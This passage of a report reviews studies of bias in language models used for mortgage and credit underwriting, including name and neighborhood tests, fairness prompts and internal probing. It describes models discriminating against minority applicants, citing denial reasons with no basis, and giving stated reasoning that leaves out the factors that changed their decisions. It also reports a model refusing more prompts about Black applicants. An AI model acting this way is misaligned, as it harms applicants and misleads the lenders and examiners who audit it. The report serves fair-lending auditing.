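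The Act also doesn't set a maximum disparity or state how much accuracy a developer must give up to reduce disparities. A credit model already in use when the duties take effect is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to keep using older models.

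## Language models as underwriters

A conventional scoring model learns only from past loans. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. To use one as an underwriter, a lender puts the application into a prompt and asks for a decision. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the lender can take whichever of "approve" and "deny" is more likely as the decision.

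A language model has no fixed set of features, so an examiner can't check a list of columns. The application might include a name, a home town, a college and a letter explaining a missed payment, and any of them could affect the answer. The model has also learned associations between groups and money from its training text. A scoring model that isn't given group membership shifts weight onto features correlated with it only if membership helps predict default in the loan data. A language model could rate a group as risky even if its members repay as well as anyone else.

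A lender can still delete names and addresses from the prompt, but it will miss more clues as the documents get longer. For whatever remains, the ban has to be an instruction, such as "do not consider race," or a habit that the developer trained into the model. The model still sees the forbidden information, so the ban works only if the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

### What lenders use language models for

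Most lenders do not let a language model decide applications by itself. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and typically predict less well from tables of numbers than established methods do. Several studies suggest using them to extract information from text for a conventional model. *LendNova* (2026) instead proposes language models that assess risk directly from credit bureau data.

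Mortgage companies mainly use language models to help with paperwork. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process, where they shorten application times and handle routine servicing. But *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) points out that laws and regulators still look for a person to hold responsible. The Mortgage Bankers Association also supports keeping a human involved (Wolak, 2026, *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*).

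Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite an industry survey in which 38 percent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. That figure is not limited to language models. They also report that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy many US mortgages, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

A language model that assists a loan officer can affect a lending decision without making it. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements and application forms. The most accurate model scored about 81 percent on a measure that gives partial credit. The researchers also added deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin."

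The models flagged 15.7 percent of deposits from senders with English names and 74 percent of those from senders with other names. Four of the models flagged every deposit whose sender's name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Across all seven models, writing these names in Latin letters lowered the flagging rate from 92 to 53 percent.

The question encourages guessing, and Arabic script would be unusual on a US bank statement. But a loan officer who relied on the answers might ask some applicants for extra documents because of the names of the people who pay them. That would come close to treating applicants differently by national origin, even though a human makes the final decision.

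### Early experiments with race in the prompt

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test of language models on mortgage applications, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model from OpenAI, whether to approve each version and at what interest rate. In further tests, they signaled race by name or city, or added an instruction. The table shows how much worse the model treated the versions that signaled a Black applicant.

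| Prompt | Gap in approval rates | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| States the applicant's race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Gives a name that most people associate with one race | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Gives the city with the state's highest or lowest Black share | Not significant | 0.06 points |
| States race and says to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 points |
| States race and says to comply with fair lending laws | About 2.5 points | About 0.25 points |

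Stating that an applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were larger for applicants with weaker finances. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Their approval gaps varied, and one model approved everyone.

The researchers then ran GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. When the prompt left out race, the model's interest rates showed no racial gap after controls for credit risk. When the prompt included race, the model gave Black borrowers substantially higher interest rates. A sample of 1,000 could miss a modest difference in delinquency, but these results suggest the model was not simply using race to improve its forecasts.

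*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five publicly downloadable models from July 2024. Each model set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants, once as white and once as Black. When the prompt included a full financial profile, all five quoted Black applicants average rates that were 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher. When it included only a credit score and race, four still quoted Black applicants higher average rates, but the fifth quoted them rates almost a full percentage point lower.

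Small changes to the prompt could reverse the gap. In the short version, one model charged Black applicants 0.31 points more when the prompt described it as a white loan officer and 0.37 points less when the prompt described it as a Black one. A lender that tested only one wording could reach the wrong conclusion about another.

Cook and Kazinnik also replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University. With full profiles, the gaps fell to between 0.01 and 0.16 points. This comparison is weaker evidence about race because nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to one church, so the university's name also signals religion.

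### Telling a model to ignore the neighborhood

In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a larger test of whether instructions can enforce a ban. They started with real applications for home purchase loans that lenders in five states had denied in 2023, all for homes in census tracts with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They matched each home's tract to a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. They then made a second version of each application that kept the applicant's finances and replaced only the tract's income and minority share with the matched tract's figures.

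This produced 8,373 matched pairs. The researchers gave both versions to four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They tested every application on each model with four prompts, three of which included an instruction about fairness.

The prompt included the tract's minority share as a percentage, so the study tests whether a model uses a racial statistic it is given, not whether it can infer a neighborhood's racial makeup from an address. A lender would have little reason to supply this figure, since Regulation B forbids treating applicants worse because of the race of people who live near the property.

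Without a fairness instruction, three of the four models denied the minority-tract versions substantially more often than the white-tract ones. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55 percent of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34 percent of the white-tract ones. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, across all combinations of state and group.

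| Fairness instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with ECOA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore neighborhood demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The most specific instruction, which named the information to ignore, worked best overall. It more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it for the finance model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on financial text. Telling the models to act as examiners widened the gap for three of the four. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, a short instruction removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. The two studies used different models, prompts and signals of race, so they can't show why instructions worked better in the 2024 experiment.

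The models also chose reasons for each denial from the nine codes that mortgage lenders report to regulators. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. Mistral-7B denied 20.9 percent of both versions for Hispanic tracts in New York, so comparing denial rates would show no disparity. But it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority-tract versions and 2.6 for the white-tract versions. It chose "other" for 51 percent of the minority-tract denials and 8 percent of the white-tract ones.

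Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority tracts, although the prompt contained no credit history. Three of the models cited collateral more often, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. A lender that copied such reasons into a denial notice would probably not meet its duty to give true and specific ones.

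Fairness instructions sometimes made the reasons less informative. When told to comply with ECOA, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons for minority-tract denials and chose "other" more often. Across the four models, "other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 35 of 60 state and group combinations under that instruction, up from 20. The number fell to 15 when the models were told to ignore neighborhood demographics. This also suggests that a specific ban works better than a general appeal to fairness.

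The test probably overstates the gaps that a lender would see. The prompts left out credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. The researchers also did not use the chat format that each model was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. They did not test the larger models that a lender would be more likely to choose.

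### Equal approvals with group information inside the model

In May 2026, two researchers at the Bank of England, Tripathy and Buckmann, published a test that found almost no racial gap in a language model's mortgage decisions. They created 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name associated with white Americans and the other with Black Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favoring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10.

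The researchers then examined Gemma's internal state as it processed each prompt in 48 steps, called layers. After each layer, the state at the last word is a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the average state for white-associated names from the average state for Black-associated names. The size of this difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the last layer. Even when large, it was about 1 percent of the size of the state.

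To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, they amplified it and added it to the state for individual applications:

new state = original state + α × average difference between the groups

When α was 40, making this change in certain middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-associated names into denials. The model evidently contained information about the two groups of names that could change its decisions.

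However, as with proxies, information that could affect a decision does not necessarily do so in ordinary use. Changing the name in an ordinary prompt corresponds to an α of about 1, and this hardly changed approvals. The smallest α in the amplification experiment was 5. At an α of 40, the researchers added a change about 40 percent as large as the state itself, far more than any name would produce.

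To check whether any two sets of names would have the same effect, the researchers also compared sets from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the signal reflects race and not just different spellings. But multiplying a smaller difference by the same α also gives a smaller push, which may explain part of the contrast. An equally large push in a random direction would be a cleaner comparison.

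The effect was also mostly one-way. Pushing approved applicants with Black-associated names toward the white average had little effect in Gemma, and no push turned many denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, the pushes worked best on applicants with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output became incoherent before the pushes reliably changed decisions. All three models approved applicants with Black-associated and white-associated names at similar rates.

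Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the developers' training suppresses the group information without removing it. This fits Gemma, where the difference almost disappears in the last layer. But it is hard to confirm that the training caused this, because Gemma approves every application without that training.

Removing the information completely may not be desirable either. For example, a model that drafts letters to applicants has to process their names, which can carry information about race. The more practical concern is whether approvals stay equal when the prompt changes. The internal results are a good reason to test more kinds of prompts, but they don't show that the model discriminated in the test it passed.

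Measuring a model's internals may also help reduce a racial gap. Cook and Kazinnik found a direction associated with race inside their models and added a correction that pushed against it. This reduced the gap in loan terms by about a third on average, and by up to 70 percent in the most biased cases. They prefer this to instructions, which they think may hide a bias without removing it.

### Factors missing from the stated reasoning

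Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender could check this text for forbidden factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a check would fail on seven models, most of them from 2025.

For loans, they used 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model read a small sample and suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or writing style. Software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor and asked the model under test to decide on both. A factor counted as an "unverbalized bias" if it passed two tests:

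- it shifted approvals in one direction by more than chance could explain
- the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed

The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. In the loan test, they found shifts of this kind in every model:

| Factor | Models affected | Whom the shift favored | Size in percentage points |
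|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 of 7 | Women | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 of 7 | Minority applicants | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | 1 of 7 | Members of minority religions | 3.7 |
| English proficiency | 3 of 7 | Proficient speakers | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | 2 of 7 | Formal writers | 3.3 to 4.4 |

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two applications with the same finances but different religious affiliations. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other after reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Each could sound reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is obvious only when the two are compared.

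The shifts by gender, race and religion favored the groups that fair lending law is usually meant to help, unlike the shifts in the 2024 mortgage experiment. The developers' efforts to prevent discrimination may have contributed, but the study did not test this. US law forbids lenders to favor either women or men because of their sex. The preference for proficient English could also disadvantage immigrants, raising a concern about national origin discrimination.

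The method can miss factors that nobody suggests, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended factor. It also leaves out any factor that a model regularly mentions, even if only to dismiss it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and then called it "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting," but it could still have used the information.

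Lenders face a related problem if they use a language model to explain the decisions of a conventional scoring model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the scores can be more persuasive than the correct one. Most proposed systems try to prevent this by giving the language model only the most important factors and forbidding it to invent numbers. A lender would still need to compare the finished explanation with the scores.

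### Discarding evidence along with the attribute

A model can obey an instruction to ignore race by ignoring everything that a person of a particular race says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found this in a game unrelated to lending. A language model had to guess which of two urns a colored chip came from. It saw one chip, and another participant reported the color of a second. The model then stated how likely that report was to be true. An answer of 0.5 meant that the report would have no effect on the guess.

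The researchers changed only the description of the participant. They tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026, several of them at two levels of reasoning effort. In the most extreme case, one of OpenAI's models treated 46 percent of the reports from Black participants as worthless, compared with 9 percent of those from white participants. When it did assess a report, it trusted Black participants slightly more. The average trust in a group combines both effects:

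average trust = (1 − share discarded) × trust when assessed + share discarded × 0.5

This gives about 0.69 for Black participants (0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5) and about 0.78 for white participants (0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5). An auditor who left out the discarded reports would conclude that the model slightly favored Black participants.

Not every model showed this pattern. Anthropic's Opus 5 never discarded a report, and another OpenAI model discarded more reports from white participants than from Black ones.

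Arnold and colleagues also tried two obvious remedies on the OpenAI model with the largest gap, at its lower reasoning setting. Warning the model that reports are not always accurate raised the share of reports it discarded from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white participants. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, the model discarded between 63 and 93 percent of the reports from every group, including participants with no description.

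Feedback worked better. In a twelve-round version, the researchers scored the model's stated trust and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of five tests. Scoring without revealing the truth made the smaller OpenAI model discard nearly every report.

A similar problem could arise in lending if a model has to judge an applicant's explanation for a missed payment. A cruder version appeared in the 2024 mortgage experiment. Bowen and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts at each prompt, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of the prompts describing a Black applicant, compared with nearly all of those describing a white applicant. A lender that measured only approval rates among completed answers would miss these refusals.

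Lenders eventually learn who repaid, so they could check whether a model gives too little weight to what some applicants say. But the feedback would take months or years instead of one round, and it would not cover applicants the lender turned down.

### Comparing the three kinds of test

A lender or examiner can compare a model's decisions, read its reasoning or measure its internal activity. Each method can find problems that the others miss.

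| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one detail and compare the decisions | Details that change the decision in the tested prompt | Effects of other details or other wording |
| Read the stated reasoning | Forbidden factors that the model mentions, and reasons with no basis in the application | Factors that change the decision without a mention |
| Measure and amplify internal signals | Group information that could affect a decision | Whether that information affects decisions in ordinary use |

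The result of an output test on Llama-3.1-8B can depend heavily on what the tester changes. Tripathy and Buckmann found no meaningful gap in the model's approvals when only the applicant's name changed, but Agarwal and colleagues found an average gap of 12 points when the prompt stated the tract's minority share. The two studies' prompts also differed in other ways, including whether they gave a credit score. A lender that ran only the name test would have missed the neighborhood effect.

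Internal tests can also miss a signal. Tripathy and Buckmann tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into smaller, more interpretable parts. They found no part that corresponded to race, although amplifying the average difference between the groups changed decisions. The lender also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide. Comparing decisions works with any model and measures what matters most under the law, so it is the most useful first test.

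The age and size of the models limit what a lender can conclude from these studies. The mortgage experiments with race in the prompt used models from 2024. The tests of neighborhoods and names used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the models in the study of stated reasoning came from 2025. Only the bank statement questions and the urn game used leading models from 2026, and neither involved a loan decision. Since the gaps varied in size and direction, a lender would have to test its own model with its own prompts, and test again whenever either changed.
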